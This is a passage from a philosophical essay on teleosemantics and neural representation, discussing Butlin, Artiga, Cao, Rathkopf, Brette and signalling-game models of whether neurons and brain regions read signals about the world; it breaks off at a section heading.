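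Butlin argues that content explains something in the bee that it does not explain in the kidneys. If we say that a bee flew to a chrysanthemum because it represented the scent of chrysanthemums, we imply that it also represented where they grow, since the scent alone would not have sent it there. We also imply a distinction between how the bee makes the flight and how it comes to make it when flowers are likely to be available. Butlin calls the second coordination. The two are different tasks, because a bee can fly to the chrysanthemums without smelling anything. In his simplified kidney, however, the release of vasopressin in response to high concentration is itself how the kidneys save more water, so explaining how they save it also explains why they do so at the right time.

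### Active and passive consumers

Butlin's next example shows that he thinks a consumer can be much less clever than the bee. When some ants release a chemical alarm signal, other ants rush towards its source. This response is stereotyped and requires no memory or inference. Yet the ants, unlike the gunpowder, seem to be doing something in response to the signal rather than merely being affected by it.

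He contrasts the ants with silk trees, which fold their leaves together at night and open them during the day. Each leaf has a joint at its base, the pulvinus, made of cells that can swell or shrink. Chemicals called leaf-opening and leaf-closing factors bind to potassium channels in the joint. Potassium ions then flow into or out of the cells, water follows, and the change in the cells' size moves the leaf. The tree's internal clock controls the levels of the two factors. The factors have a producer and a consumer, and the leaf's movements match the time of day, but the pulvinus looks as passive as the gunpowder.

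Butlin considers three ways to make this contrast precise. One is that a consumer is active if it can respond to the same signal in more than one way. More than one response must be part of its function, because almost anything can respond differently by malfunctioning. But suppose that silk trees also produced a substance that blocked the leaf-closing factor, so that the leaves sometimes stayed open when the factor was present. The pulvinus would then have two proper responses to the factor, but it would be no more active than before, because the flexibility would come from the blocking substance.

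Perhaps, instead, a consumer is active if it can produce the same behaviour in response to something other than the signal. The ants seem to meet this condition if we describe their behaviour as turning and running, which they do for many reasons, but not if we describe it as responding to an alarm, which they do only when there is an alarm signal. But suppose another organ also detected concentrated blood and released a second hormone that made the kidneys save water. The kidneys would then meet the condition, although vasopressin would still work exactly as it does now.

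Butlin's own proposal looks inside the consumer. He first defines two mechanisms:

- The minimal sensitive mechanism for a signal is the narrowest mechanism whose function includes behaving differently when the signal is present.
- The minimal generative mechanism for a behaviour is the narrowest mechanism with the function of generating that behaviour.

A signal meets the separate mechanisms condition if its minimal sensitive mechanism is separate from the minimal generative mechanism for at least one behaviour the signal causes. Two mechanisms are separate if neither is a component of the other, even if they share parts or both belong to a larger mechanism.

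| Signal | Minimal sensitive mechanism | Minimal generative mechanism | Separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf-opening factor | the potassium channels | the whole pulvinus, which opens the leaf | no |
| Vasopressin | the part of the kidney that responds to the hormone | the larger mechanism that returns water to the blood | no |
| Ants' alarm signal | the mechanism that detects the chemical and activates the motor system | the motor system, which turns the ant and makes it run | yes |
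| Bee's scent state | the brain mechanisms that respond to the state | the motor system, which produces the flight | yes |

The condition also deals with the two imaginary cases. A blocking substance would not remove the potassium channels from the pulvinus, nor would a second hormone remove the vasopressin-responsive part from the water-saving mechanism.

Butlin imposes the condition because it picks out the cases where content has something to explain. If an ant's motor system has its own function of generating runs, we can explain how the ant runs without mentioning the alarm signal. But we need the signal to explain how the ant comes to run towards the source when there is cause for alarm. If the two mechanisms are not separate, content has no such further fact to explain.

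Butlin suggests that the condition may be sufficient for a state with a producer and a consumer to be a representation. He does not claim that it is necessary, and he leaves open whether a state could also qualify through perceptual constancy. His approach differs from Rosa Cao's earlier requirement that consumers be flexible. He admits that the condition is harder to apply inside the brain, where it is often unclear which behaviour a signal causes.

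The condition may be too easy to meet, because very little complexity is enough. In a boiler that uses one burner to heat both the radiators and the tap water, a control unit lights the burner when it receives a signal from the thermostat or when someone turns on a tap. The control unit and the burner are separate mechanisms, so the thermostat's signal represents that the room is cold. In an older boiler, the signal might open a valve that is part of the burner, and then it would represent nothing. Many people would say that both signals are representations, and many would say that neither is, but few would expect the answer to depend on how the boiler is wired. Butlin could reply that it does, because only the first boiler has one mechanism for heating and another for controlling when to heat.

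### The case for being liberal

Artiga defends the view that these theories try to avoid, that many detectors (states that respond to a specific stimulus and have a specific effect) are representations. Todd Ganson also defends representations in inflexible animals. In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, he describes the dispute as one between liberals and "chauvinists", who accept representational explanations only when a behaviour does not depend on one particular stimulus.

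Artiga's main target is an argument that he finds in Burge, Sterelny, Schulte and several others:

1. A state is a representation only if calling it one helps to explain something.
2. Causes, correlations and functions completely explain what detectors do.
3. If they do, calling a detector a representation explains nothing.
4. So detectors are not representations.

Artiga rejects the third step. If we explain a pond's freezing solely in terms of H₂O molecules, we have not shown that the pond contained no water, because water is H₂O. Likewise, if being a representation consists in having certain functions, an explanation in terms of those functions does not compete with one in terms of representation. The argument works only if teleosemantics is false, which is what the argument's supporters wanted to show. Artiga adds that the first step is too strong if it means that representation must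 be the best way to explain every case, since a property can be important in the central cases and of little use in simple ones.

This is a good answer to Burge, but it is less effective against Schulte and Butlin, who also identify representation with an arrangement of functions but disagree with Artiga about which one. The reply from identity could be used to defend any choice of arrangement, however bad. If we defined a "gift" as anything that one organ passes to another, vasopressin would be a gift, and a biochemical explanation of its effects would not compete with one in terms of gifts, but we would still have no reason to adopt the definition. Schulte makes a related complaint in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019), arguing that the exclusion argument is not the real explanatory challenge to the liberal view and that Artiga has not answered the real one.

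Artiga also replies to Sterelny's comparison of ants and plovers. They might differ in content, since ants could represent the chemicals while plovers represent predators. He prefers a stronger reply, that the ants' behaviour also has a robust explanation that mentions corpses. Ants could have evolved to recognise dead nestmates by other chemicals or by their lack of movement, and would still have removed them. Some species of ants, bees and termites do seem to use different cues. If we say they all represent dead nestmates, we can describe what they have in common.

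One objection is that a plover can use different cues tomorrow, whereas the ants' evolutionary history would have to change before they could. Artiga answers that innate human representations also depend on fixed cues. In 2008, David Rakison and Jaime Derringer found evidence that five-month-old infants respond in a special way to pictures with the shape of a spider. If the infants have an innate representation of spiders, it depends on cues such as a small body and curved legs. But this example may not do much to support Artiga's argument about the ants. Infants can presumably recognise curved legs at different distances and in different light, so they may already be using a constancy mechanism. Artiga could reply that the mechanism would explain how infants represent a shape, and that something else must make their state represent spiders.

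Artiga's positive case, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, is more persuasive. He argues that detectors do what we expect representations to do, and uses crickets as an example. Bats hunt crickets by emitting ultrasound. A field cricket has 60 to 70 auditory receptors in its front legs, and about a quarter respond mainly to high frequencies, including ultrasound. These activate a neuron called AN2, whose firing is necessary and sufficient for the cricket to begin steering away. Because AN2 fires both in rapid bursts and in isolated spikes, researchers asked which carries the signal. They found that the bursts accurately indicate increases in loudness and reliably predict the cricket's response, while the isolated spikes do not.

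We can ask which pattern controls the cricket's steering without assuming that either pattern means anything. But the researchers also compared how accurately the patterns indicated events outside the cricket, and it is natural to call this a question about representation.

Artiga also appeals to errors. Pheromone traps lure male clothes moths by imitating the scent of a female. The scent alone doesn't fully explain why a moth flies into the trap, because we also want to know why this scent attracts it. To answer that, we have to mention females, even though there is no female near the trap to cause anything. A critic can say that the function of the moth's detector is to steer it towards females, but Artiga thinks this already comes close to saying what the state represents.

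Butlin could probably accept much of what Artiga says about crickets and moths. A cricket can turn for many reasons, so the mechanism that turns it seems to be separate from the one that responds to the AN2 neuron. The same is likely true of ants that carry corpses, since they also carry other things. Butlin's and Artiga's conditions differ more clearly in what they imply about plants and hormones.

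Artiga suggests two ways to exclude the strangest cases. One is to require that the connection between a signal and what it stands for be arbitrary, meaning that a different signal could have done the same job. The other is to require that the response succeed because of something other than the signal itself. Telling someone where to find food meets this requirement, but giving them food doesn't, because the food itself does them good. Saliva seems to fail both tests, because it helps to digest the food and few other substances could replace it. The spark in the pistol would probably fail the first, since only something hot will light the powder. *Representation Re-construed* proposes that scientists attribute representations of this kind only to systems that they construe as organisms. That would exclude the pistol, but construing is itself a mental act with content, so the regress of interpretation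 would return.

Vasopressin is harder to exclude by Artiga's tests. Another molecule could have done its job if the kidneys had evolved to respond to that molecule instead, and the hormone does not itself put water into the blood. Artiga accepts that it is a representation. He points out that biologists compare the endocrine system with the nervous system and call hormones chemical messengers, so the conclusion may sound stranger to philosophers than to biologists. But Butlin's objection was that biologists could explain everything the hormone does without such talk. Artiga's best evidence that content is useful comes from animals whose senses can mislead them about something outside their bodies, and he offers no comparable case for the kidneys.

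## Whether neurons and brain regions are consumers of signals about the world

Neuroscience textbooks say that neurons send information to one another, which suggests that a brain is full of small producers and consumers. In 2012 the philosopher Rosa Cao argued that this picture is mostly wrong if the information is supposed to be about the world outside the body. She agrees with Millikan that content depends on what a receiver does with a signal, but she thinks that neurons make poor receivers. Her argument goes roughly like this:

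1. A signal has content for a receiver only if the receiver is competent, meaning that it can gain rewards from its environment by acting on the signals it gets.
2. The receiver must also have some flexibility in how it responds to the signal.
3. The environment in which a neuron acts consists of other cells.
4. So signals between neurons have a weak kind of content at best, and it is not about the outside world.
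5. Most groups of neurons in sensory areas are cut off from the outside world in the same way.
6. So representing the world takes a receiver at the level of the whole organism.

A vervet that hears an eagle call is competent, because it can hide and so stay alive. In words that Artiga quotes, Cao's receiver "must be able to act in the world to affect its own outcomes". The second premise would exclude gunpowder, which can only explode when a spark reaches it. (Butlin's condition about separate mechanisms was a later attempt to do this job without requiring flexibility.)

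Cao allows that a neuron's firing can carry a great deal of correlational information about flies or faces, but she claims that this information is not available to the neurons themselves as content.

### What a neuron can do with its input

The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2013) describes incoming spikes as a neuron's way of sensing the world, and producing a spike or releasing molecules as its ways of acting on it. Neurons in the brain usually receive input at thousands of synapses, although the number can range from 1 to 100,000. At each synapse, another cell releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the neuron's membrane. Suppose the voltage must rise by 15 millivolts for the neuron to fire, and each input raises it by half a millivolt. Then 30 inputs arriving close together will make it fire. If all the synapses are equally strong, any 30 will have this effect,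 whether a fly or an experimenter's electrode set them off.

It is harder to say what rewards a neuron. Its supplies come from other parts of the body. Nearby blood vessels provide oxygen and glucose, and many developing neurons die without growth factors from the cells they connect to. When a frog swallows a fly, the food eventually reaches all the frog's neurons, including those that played no part in the catch. Selection and learning may reward neurons less directly, but on any particular occasion a neuron can do little to improve its own situation except by affecting its neighbours.

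Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, gives a further reason for doubt by comparing neurons with bacteria. Some bacteria release a signalling molecule when they detect that they are crowded, and their neighbours respond by joining them in a biofilm, which may keep the colony attached to a surface where there is food. A bacterium has descendants, so selection can favour bacteria that respond well to the signal. Most neurons never divide, so they leave no descendants and have no evolutionary interests of their own in the ordinary sense. A bacterium may therefore qualify as a receiver where a neuron does not.

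The fifth premise extends the argument to larger parts of the brain. Most patterns of activity in a mammal's sensory areas cannot move a muscle on their own, because other neurons lie in between. Cao concludes that these areas can change the state of the brain but cannot act directly on anything outside it, so they are at most "representers of other brain regions". Only neurons organised to connect input from the world with action on it are fully competent. The frog's prey-catching system comes much closer to this than our visual cortex does, which Artiga suggests may explain why teleosemantics has been so easy to apply to frogs.

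Artiga thinks that many of Cao's difficulties come from her version of teleosemantics. Cao requires receivers to be competent, flexible agents that act for their own benefit, while Millikan, Papineau and Shea require only that a receiver have a function. The complaint is fair. The mechanism that fires a frog's tongue gains nothing for itself, but it has a function, just as kidneys do. If a receiver has to benefit from its own actions in the world, the tongue mechanism isn't a receiver and only the frog can be one. Cao's conclusion about organisms is then very close to her first premise.

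But dropping the premise does not solve the problem of isolation, which Artiga himself counts as a real difficulty for teleosemantics. Take a neuron deep in a frog's visual system that has the function of firing when certain inputs arrive. We can explain how neurons of this kind performed that function in the past by mentioning only the cells around them. The explanation has to mention flies only if we include a later effect, such as the frog being fed, and then we need a reason for choosing that effect. This is the old question of whether the frog's signal is about catching, swallowing or digesting, but with many more steps to choose from. A theory might overcome the problem by treating neurons as links in a chain or parts of a larger group, but it has to show how content gets from one end of the process to the other.

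### Where one receiver ends and the next begins

In the vervet case, it is clear which monkey is calling and which is listening. In 2013 Godfrey-Smith pointed out that these roles are less clear in brains. If every neuron affects some neurons and is affected by others, we can describe any neuron's firing as a signal, as the reception of a signal, or as the sending of another one.

In a chain of five neurons, A to E, where each makes the next one fire, the signal could be the firing of B, C or D, and the consumer could be the next neuron alone or any longer stretch that starts with it. That already gives six ways to pick out a signal and its consumer. The choice affects the signal's content. If B's firing is the signal and C alone is the consumer, the consumer's job is to make D fire. If the consumer is everything from C to E, and E moves the tongue, its job could be to catch flies.

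Neurons may not be the right units of signaling. In a later paper, *Signaling in the Brain* (2022), Cao observes that synapses fit the idea of sending and receiving spikes better than whole neurons do. Glial cells such as astrocytes, which are not neurons, may also send signals.

Artiga replies that scientists spend much of their time finding out where the brain's mechanisms begin and end, and that they don't draw these boundaries arbitrarily. His evidence is a debate about how we recognise faces. Three areas seem to be mainly responsible for the visual analysis of faces, including the fusiform face area and the occipital face area. According to one hypothesis, the occipital area first detects a face and sends its output to the fusiform area, which identifies whose face it is. According to another, the fusiform area first registers roughly that there is a face, and the occipital area then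 analyses the details. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that something is a face, which counts against the first hypothesis. Artiga takes the researchers to be arguing about which area is the sender and which is the receiver, though they rarely use those words.

A second dispute was about the size of the receiver. Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues suspected that the fusiform area responded to anything a person had become expert at recognising, not just faces. They trained people to identify invented objects called greebles. After the training, the right fusiform gyrus no longer responded significantly more to faces than to greebles. Defenders of a specialised face area answered that Gauthier's team had measured too large a region. A neighbouring area responds to bodies, and measuring the two together may make the preference for faces disappear. In Artiga's terms,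 these defenders had made the receiver smaller and more precise.

These examples provide evidence about where the boundaries are, but less about what makes a region a consumer. Researchers distinguished the face area from the body area mainly by which stimuli each responds to, and a producer of signals about faces would also respond to faces. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on the separate question of what a consumer does with its input. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. So the area's activity affects what a person sees and can do. Cao can accept this, because it is the person who recognises a friend and benefits from it.

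Artiga also admits that the brain's wiring is a problem for the simple model of one sender and one receiver. Early visual areas send signals to later areas and get signals back, and the returning signals seem to affect how the early areas respond to features such as orientation and brightness. Each area therefore both sends signals to the other and receives them, so finding the boundary between them does not settle which one is the consumer.

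Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Cao's. He argues that a representation has to be an input to something, and that signals in a brain come together only in individual neurons. Suppose that about 73,000 out of a million cells in someone's right visual cortex are active while they look at a scene, and that only about 8 per cent of these active cells connect to cells in a particular part of the temporal lobe and about 26 per cent to cells in part of the prefrontal cortex. Nothing receives the whole pattern of activity, so on his view the pattern does not represent the scene. Edwards concludes that a brain contains a huge number of different representations at once, each with a single cell as its consumer.

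Edwards seems to be right that no part of the brain surveys the whole pattern. But receiving signals doesn't make a cell a consumer of signals about the scene, since kidney cells receive signals too. Edwards also argues that a receiver's effects cannot contribute to the content of its input, because the receiver has access only to the input. Consumer-based theories don't require the receiver to have access to anything more. On Millikan's theory, the fact that flies fed earlier frogs helps determine what the input to a frog's tongue mechanism represents, even though the mechanism has no access to that fact.

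### Bits per second

Cao's view fits a common division of labour in which psychologists talk about what whole animals represent, while people who study single neurons measure quantities of information without asking what it means. Rathkopf accepts much of the case for this division but thinks the division is too simple, because the measurements make sense only in a system where signals have meaning.

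The measurements use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the state of the stimulus and Y is the neuron's response, then

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

H(X) is the uncertainty about the stimulus, and H(X | Y) is what remains once we know the response. Suppose that a puff of air can reach a cricket from four equally likely directions. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the neuron's spikes always rule out two of the four directions, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the spikes carry 1 bit about the direction. Rathkopf gives some estimates from a well-known review of 1999:

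| Neuron | Bits per second | Coding efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Frog, auditory | 133 | 90% |
| Cricket, sensory | 294 | 50% |
| Electric fish, sensory | 200 | 50% |

Coding efficiency is the share of the variation in a neuron's firing that carries information about the stimulus. For the frog, the total variation is about 148 bits per second (133/0.9), of which 133, or about 90%, carry information about sound.

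Rathkopf argues that these figures report more than correlations. Almost any two neurons in a brain are correlated to some extent, yet researchers treat a high rate as an achievement of the neuron. To measure the rate, they have to choose stimuli that suit what the neuron is for. The rate also depends on how the signal is read. Rathkopf's example is a picture of a puppy with a terrorist's instructions hidden in the file. The modem that downloads it may be handling two megabits, while the person waiting for it gets 1 bit, "attack" or "wait". So he thinks that when neuroscientists say a neuron transmits 133 bits per second, they are committed to the claim that the neuron is part of a system that uses information about the world.

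The argument shows that these measurements depend on assumptions about function, but function is not the same as content. We could also measure how many bits per second vasopressin carries about the concentration of the blood, under conditions chosen to suit the hormone's function, without settling whether the hormone represents anything. Rathkopf thinks that neurons evolved high information rates because this lets the whole brain do more with a limited number of cells. He doesn't claim that selection shaped a neuron's spikes to convey some definite content. He and Cao therefore disagree less than it first appears, since both locate meaning in the larger system.

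### Codes that only the experimenter reads

Some neuroscientists raise a related objection to their own field's claims about what neurons encode. In a typical experiment, researchers show an animal bars at various angles and record how fast a neuron fires. If they can work out the angle from the firing rate, they say that the neuron encodes orientation. Brette, in *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, argues that a code requires two parties who agree on it, as the users of Morse code do. The experimenter can match firing rates to angles by observing both, but the animal has only its neurons. Brette compares its position to that of someone with an unmarked thermometer. The liquid follows the temperature as closely as in any other thermometer, but its level is useless to a person who does not already know how the two are related. Likewise, nothing available to a single neuron could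 show that "10 Hz means horizontal bar" is false.

Brette's objection is strong against the idea that one part of the brain translates another part's activity into facts about the world. It is weaker against teleosemantics, because a consumer does not have to know what a signal means. Bees can follow a dance without a key to translate it, because the history of their response determines what the dance means. Brette's point does apply to the choice of content, though. Experimenters can describe a neuron's activity in terms of orientation even if orientation is not what mattered to any consumer.

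Brette thinks that what an organism can learn are relations between its actions and its sensations. He borrows an example from Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë in which someone is exploring the sea in an underwater vessel when a monster mixes up all the vessel's cables. The explorer can no longer tell which lever does what or which dial measures what, and has to find out by pulling levers and watching the dials. Only something that can both sense and move could do this, so Brette, like Cao, places the reader at the level of the organism, but for a different reason.

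György Buzsáki (2010), in *Neural syntax*, also wants to define brain signals by what reads them, but his readers can be very small. Neuroscientists have long thought that groups of neurons called cell assemblies are the basic units of brain activity, and have usually identified an assembly by the stimulus that activates it. On Buzsáki's definition, neurons form an assembly if they fire within the period over which a reader adds up its inputs, whether or not they are connected to one another. Edelman reproduces this definition for students in *Psych 3140/6140*. Suppose two neurons fire 5 milliseconds apart and a third fires 100 milliseconds later. Only the first two form an assembly for a reader that adds up inputs over 20 milliseconds, but all three do for one that adds them up over 200 milliseconds. Assemblies are therefore defined relative to something in the brain rather than to the experimenter.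 This doesn't give an assembly a content, because a reader in this sense is only something that responds.

Baker and colleagues, including Cao, distinguish several things researchers may mean when they say a brain state represents something. They may mean that it carries information, that the information is useful and in a form other parts of the brain could use, or that the brain actually uses it. The output of the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but a simple decoder (a program that estimates the stimulus from recorded activity) cannot extract it. Later visual areas put the information into a form that such a decoder can use. Successful decoding shows only that the brain could use the information, and experiments have found that some decodable information has no effect on behaviour.

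In a podcast discussion from The Transmitter (2025), Cao said that neuroscientists should be free to use the word "representation" for states that have little to do with mental representation, but she objected to switching between the two senses and pretending that this explains something. The philosopher Edouard Machery replied that neuroscientists do distinguish the two senses.

To show that a signal is actually used, researchers have to interfere with the brain. In one kind of experiment, a monkey watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many neurons carry information about the movement of particular dots, but perhaps only some of them affect the decision. When researchers alter activity in a visual area called MT, the monkey's judgements change, which is why they say that MT represents motion. In the standard test, researchers stimulate some neurons to see whether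 the animal's reports change, and silence them to see whether it gets worse at the task. So neuroscientists often find out what a signal is for by watching what the whole animal does, much as Cao would expect. But Baker and colleagues also allow for use by another part of the brain, such as a working memory system that stores something the animal never acts on. If only the whole organism can be a consumer, we would have to explain how that memory can still be about the world.

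## Whether many low-level readers can make up one system-level reader

A frog contains millions of low-level readers, which are cells and groups of cells that respond to signals from other cells. Hardly any of them ever comes into contact with a fly, and the frog can catch flies only because these cells signal to one another. If each part reads only its neighbours' signals, what makes the whole frog a reader of signals about the world?

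One problem is how a signal deep inside the frog can be about flies when the cell that receives it responds only to other cells. A second is when a collection of readers counts as a further reader with a response of its own. Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out that a reader is "not just everything downstream" of a signal, so we can't solve the second problem by counting everything the signal affects as its reader. If we did, the reader of the frog's signal would include the heron that eats the frog the next day.

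### Putting partial signals together

Cao concludes that only whole organisms read signals about the world, because most neurons are cut off from it. Artiga replies with signalling games in which several players form a network. Skyrms (2008) describes a simple game of this kind, with two senders and one receiver, in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*.

The world is in one of four states, S1 to S4, assumed to be equally likely. The first sender sees only whether the state is in {S1, S2} or {S3, S4}, and signals red or green. The second sees only whether it is in {S1, S3} or {S2, S4}, and signals blue or yellow. The receiver sees both signals and chooses among four acts, one of which is right for each state. All three players get 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is wrong.

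| | Blue (S1 or S3) | Yellow (S2 or S4) |
|---|---|---|
| Red (S1 or S2) | S1, so A1 | S2, so A2 |
| Green (S3 or S4) | S3, so A3 | S4, so A4 |

The uncertainty about the state is 2 bits, and each signal removes 1 bit. A receiver that uses both signals is always right. With one signal it has to guess between two states and is right half the time, and with neither it is right a quarter of the time. The receiver can therefore match its acts to four states that neither sender can fully tell apart.

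Skyrms shows that the signalling systems are the only strict equilibria of this game, and that they can evolve but don't have to. For example, the second sender and the receiver can settle into a pooling equilibrium, where that sender always signals blue and the receiver ignores it. The payoff is then 0.5 instead of 1. The receiver must therefore have come to use both signals, not just be connected to both senders.

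Artiga compares the game to the way we locate sounds. Neurons in the medial superior olive, a part of the brainstem, each receive input from both ears. Some are closer to the left ear and some to the right, so the signals from the two ears travel different distances to reach them. Suppose a sound from the right reaches the right ear 0.3 milliseconds before the left. The neuron that responds most strongly will be one whose path from the right ear takes 0.3 milliseconds longer than its path from the left, because the two signals reach it together. Different neurons therefore respond best to sounds from different directions.

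The comparison is not exact, because each signal in the game is informative by itself, while the time at which a sound reaches one ear gives no information about its direction. The game comes closer if there are only two acts, one right in S1 and S4, the other right in S2 and S3. After a red signal, S1 and S2 are possible, so each act still has an even chance of being right, and the same is true after a blue signal. Each signal alone carries 0 bits about which act is right, but the two together carry 1 bit. So a reader can respond to something that none of its inputs carries any information about on its own.

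Even so, the brainstem neuron is another low-level reader, which responds only to other cells. Combining signals explains how a brain can distinguish directions, but not yet why the combined signal is about a sound in the world.

### Readers in the middle of a chain

The problem is clearer in a chain, where the middle reader neither observes the world nor acts on it. In Artiga's example, a sender sees which of two states obtains and signals B or C. An intermediary sees only this signal and produces D or F. A receiver sees only D or F and performs A1 or A2. All three get the same payoff, which depends on whether the final act fits the original state. In one signalling system, the players do this:

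S1 → B → D → A1

S2 → C → F → A2

The sense of touch has a similar layout. Neurons from the skin carry signals to neurons in the brainstem, which pass them to neurons in the thalamus, which pass them to the cortex.

Models like these show that chains can evolve and that their members can acquire functions. Artiga says he has not addressed what determines the content of the signals, but Millikan's theory suggests an answer. The intermediary's habit of producing D after B survived because it led to the right act, and A1 was the right act only in state S1. So B and D both represent S1.

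Suppose instead that the intermediary gets a reward whenever it turns B into D or C into F, whatever the receiver does next. Its habit would survive even if the receiver always performed the wrong act. We would no longer need to mention S1 to explain why the habit survived, so on Millikan's theory there would be no reason to say that B represents S1 to the intermediary. The connections between the players are the same in both cases, but in the first case the intermediary is linked to the world because its reward depends on what happens at the far end of the chain.

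The chain as a whole also follows a rule. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith note, a sender's rule and a receiver's rule combine into a single rule that takes states to acts. If s, i and r are the rules of the sender, intermediary and receiver, then

r(i(s(S1))) = A1 and r(i(s(S2))) = A2.

Four sets of rules give this result. The sender can use B and C either way round, the intermediary can use D and F either way round, and those two rules determine the receiver's. Someone who saw only the chain's input and output could discover that it performs A1 in S1, but not whether B or C represents S1 inside it.

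Mistakes can also occur in only one part of the chain. If the intermediary responds to B with F, then B is true, F is false, and a receiver that responds correctly to F performs the wrong act. If the receiver also makes a mistake, the act will be right, but only by luck.

### Three ways to reward a neuron

So it matters whether the parts of a brain share a reward. A payoff in these models is only something that makes a strategy more likely to be used again, so neurons can receive one without wanting anything. Artiga uses Cao's distinction between three levels at which a strategy can become more likely to be used again.

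| Level | How a neuron's strategy gains | What the neuron's input would be about if this were the only reward |
|---|---|---|
| The cell | Support cells supply more fuel after intense activity, and connections strengthen between neurons that are active together | the activity of neighbouring cells |
| The group | A population of neurons performs its task well, and learning preserves the pattern that led to success | whatever the task depends on |
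| The organism | The animal survives and reproduces, so its offspring have neurons that behave the same way | flies, predators, mates and so on |

The last column goes beyond what Artiga says, but it follows from applying Millikan's theory to each reward separately. A neuron usually depends on all three at once. It can get the third reward only with the help of many other cells, but that is normal for the parts of an organism. In Artiga's example, the gallbladder has the function of storing bile, although stored bile is useless without a working liver and intestine.

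The rewards can also conflict. Suppose that a neuron in the frog can either pass signals on accurately or fire all the time. Accurate signalling gives it a local reward of 2, and constant firing gives it 3 but halves the frog's success at catching flies. Let w be the weight of the shared reward, with full success counting as 1. Accurate signalling does better only if

2 + w > 3 + 0.5w, which means w > 2.

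If the shared reward has less weight than this, the neuron will tend to fire constantly, even though the frog then goes hungry. The parts can make up a stable reader only if the success of the whole has enough influence on what each part does.

In organisms, the shared reward can have this influence. Skyrms considers versions of the two-sender game in which the players belong to three separate populations, and one in which each individual inherits a rule for every role. A frog resembles an individual in the latter version, because a single genome contributes to the development of its eyes, brain and muscles. But a frog's parts always play with one another, so if they fail to coordinate, the whole set of rules does badly, and no part can be paired with a better partner.

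A person's successive stages are less unified than the parts of a brain in one respect. Godfrey-Smith (2013), in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, treats memory as messages sent from an earlier self to a later one. In their later paper, Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that each stage, unlike a part of the brain, has its own full set of beliefs and desires, and that the preferences of different stages can conflict. Someone who hides cigarettes at night may be trying to keep their morning self from smoking them. The morning self can also understand a note left on the table without help from the earlier stage. A neuron lacks this independence, so it is a worse candidate for a reader by itself but a more dependable part of a larger one.

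### Signals that go both ways

In the games so far, signals travel only from the senses towards action, but in brains they also travel back. Artiga models this with another of Skyrms's games. The second player faces one of two problems and signals to the first player which one it is. The first player can find out whether the state is in {S1, S2} or {S3, S4}, or whether it is in {S1, S3} or {S2, S4}, but not both. The first player makes the observation that suits the problem and signals the result to the second player, who then acts.

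Suppose the two problems are equally common, each requires a different observation, and each offers two acts. With signals in both directions, the players are always right. If the first player always makes the same observation, the players are right every time with one problem and half the time with the other, which is 75 per cent overall. The signal back to the first player therefore improves the players' results by indicating what to look for, although it carries no information about the state of the world.

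Vision may work partly like this. In a 1998 experiment that Artiga describes, Hupé and colleagues showed macaques a bar moving across a chequered background. When they inactivated a later visual area, V5, by cooling it, earlier areas responded less, especially when the bar was hard to make out, and in some cases stopped responding. An earlier area's signals can therefore depend on the area that receives them. Artiga treats V5 and the mechanisms of attention as the second player. That fits the anatomy, but the experiment shows only that V5 affects the earlier areas, not that its signals to them have the content the model would give them.

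According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain generally works by passing signals up and down a hierarchy of models of the world. Each model predicts the input of the model below it, which sends back a signal of how wrong the prediction was. In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) treat each model as both a sender and a receiver. They describe what the signals would represent if brains contained such hierarchies, without claiming to know that brains do.

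Their main example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. No model in the rat's brain has direct access to the lever, but the predictions guide the lower models in a way that leads the rat to press it. Pain and Mann argue that we can fully explain this success only by mentioning a relation between the predictions and the lever. The predictions are therefore about the lever. The error signals are about how wrong the predictions were, so they represent something about other representations.

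Pain and Mann argue that a model further from the senses can inform one that is closer to them, though this may seem odd. They give the example of an analyst who never leaves the house and depends on letters from servants. If there are many servants and they are forgetful, the analyst may end up with more information than any one of them, and can tell one servant something new that another reported.

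A further difficulty is that the models' most basic function, on this account, is to reduce prediction error. Following the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, Pain and Mann think this amounts to representing the world accurately, although they allow that reducing error sometimes makes a model less accurate, as in certain illusions. But if reducing error were the only reward, a model could do just as well with any predictable input, even one unrelated to levers. The lever is part of the explanation because pressing it brought food, and the rat's learning preserved whatever had led to the food. As in the chain, the content depends on a reward to the whole animal.

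### Replacing a clever reader with simple ones

The regress of interpreters can also arise inside the brain. Its signals may seem to need a "homunculus", or little person, to understand them, and that homunculus would need another inside its own head. In the 1970s Daniel Dennett proposed that homunculi are harmless as long as each is less intelligent than the system it helps to explain. We divide a clever reader into a team of simpler ones, then divide those again, until each job is simple enough for a machine to do.

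To illustrate the method, we can take the receiver in the two-sender game, which seems to need some intelligence to work out the state from two clues, and replace it with four units, each connected to one act. The first unit fires when red and blue arrive together, the second when red and yellow do, and the other two respond to the remaining pairs. Together the units do everything the receiver did, though none of them compares the four states or works anything out. The neurons that locate sounds are real examples of such units.

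Dennett's method of dividing a reader into simpler ones stops the regress of interpreters, because the last readers in the series only have to respond to their inputs. It explains how a system can respond as it does without a clever part, but not why any of the activity is about the world. We can divide a combination lock's "recognition" of the right number in the same way, because the lock opens only when several simple parts are each in the right position. But the positions of its wheels do not represent anything outside the lock. To explain what a system's signals represent, we still need something like the history of success that teleosemantics appeals to.

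It also matters where the division ends. *Scale-Free Communication?* (Rorot, 2025) describes the biologist Michael Levin's proposal to divide the abilities of animals with brains into those of simpler cognitive systems, down to single cells. If the cells are still cognitive systems, their cognition also needs explaining, and the division has to go further.

Rorot used a collection of over a million scientific articles to study what biologists and cognitive scientists mean by "communication". He concludes that the word has the same core meaning for cells and for whole organisms, since both uses involve a sender, a receiver and a signal, but that scientists work out what the signals mean differently in the two cases. This is evidence about how scientists talk, so it can't settle what cells represent. But it fits the point about the lock, that the same arrangement of parts at two levels does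 not show that both levels have the same kind of content.

### A calculation or an action

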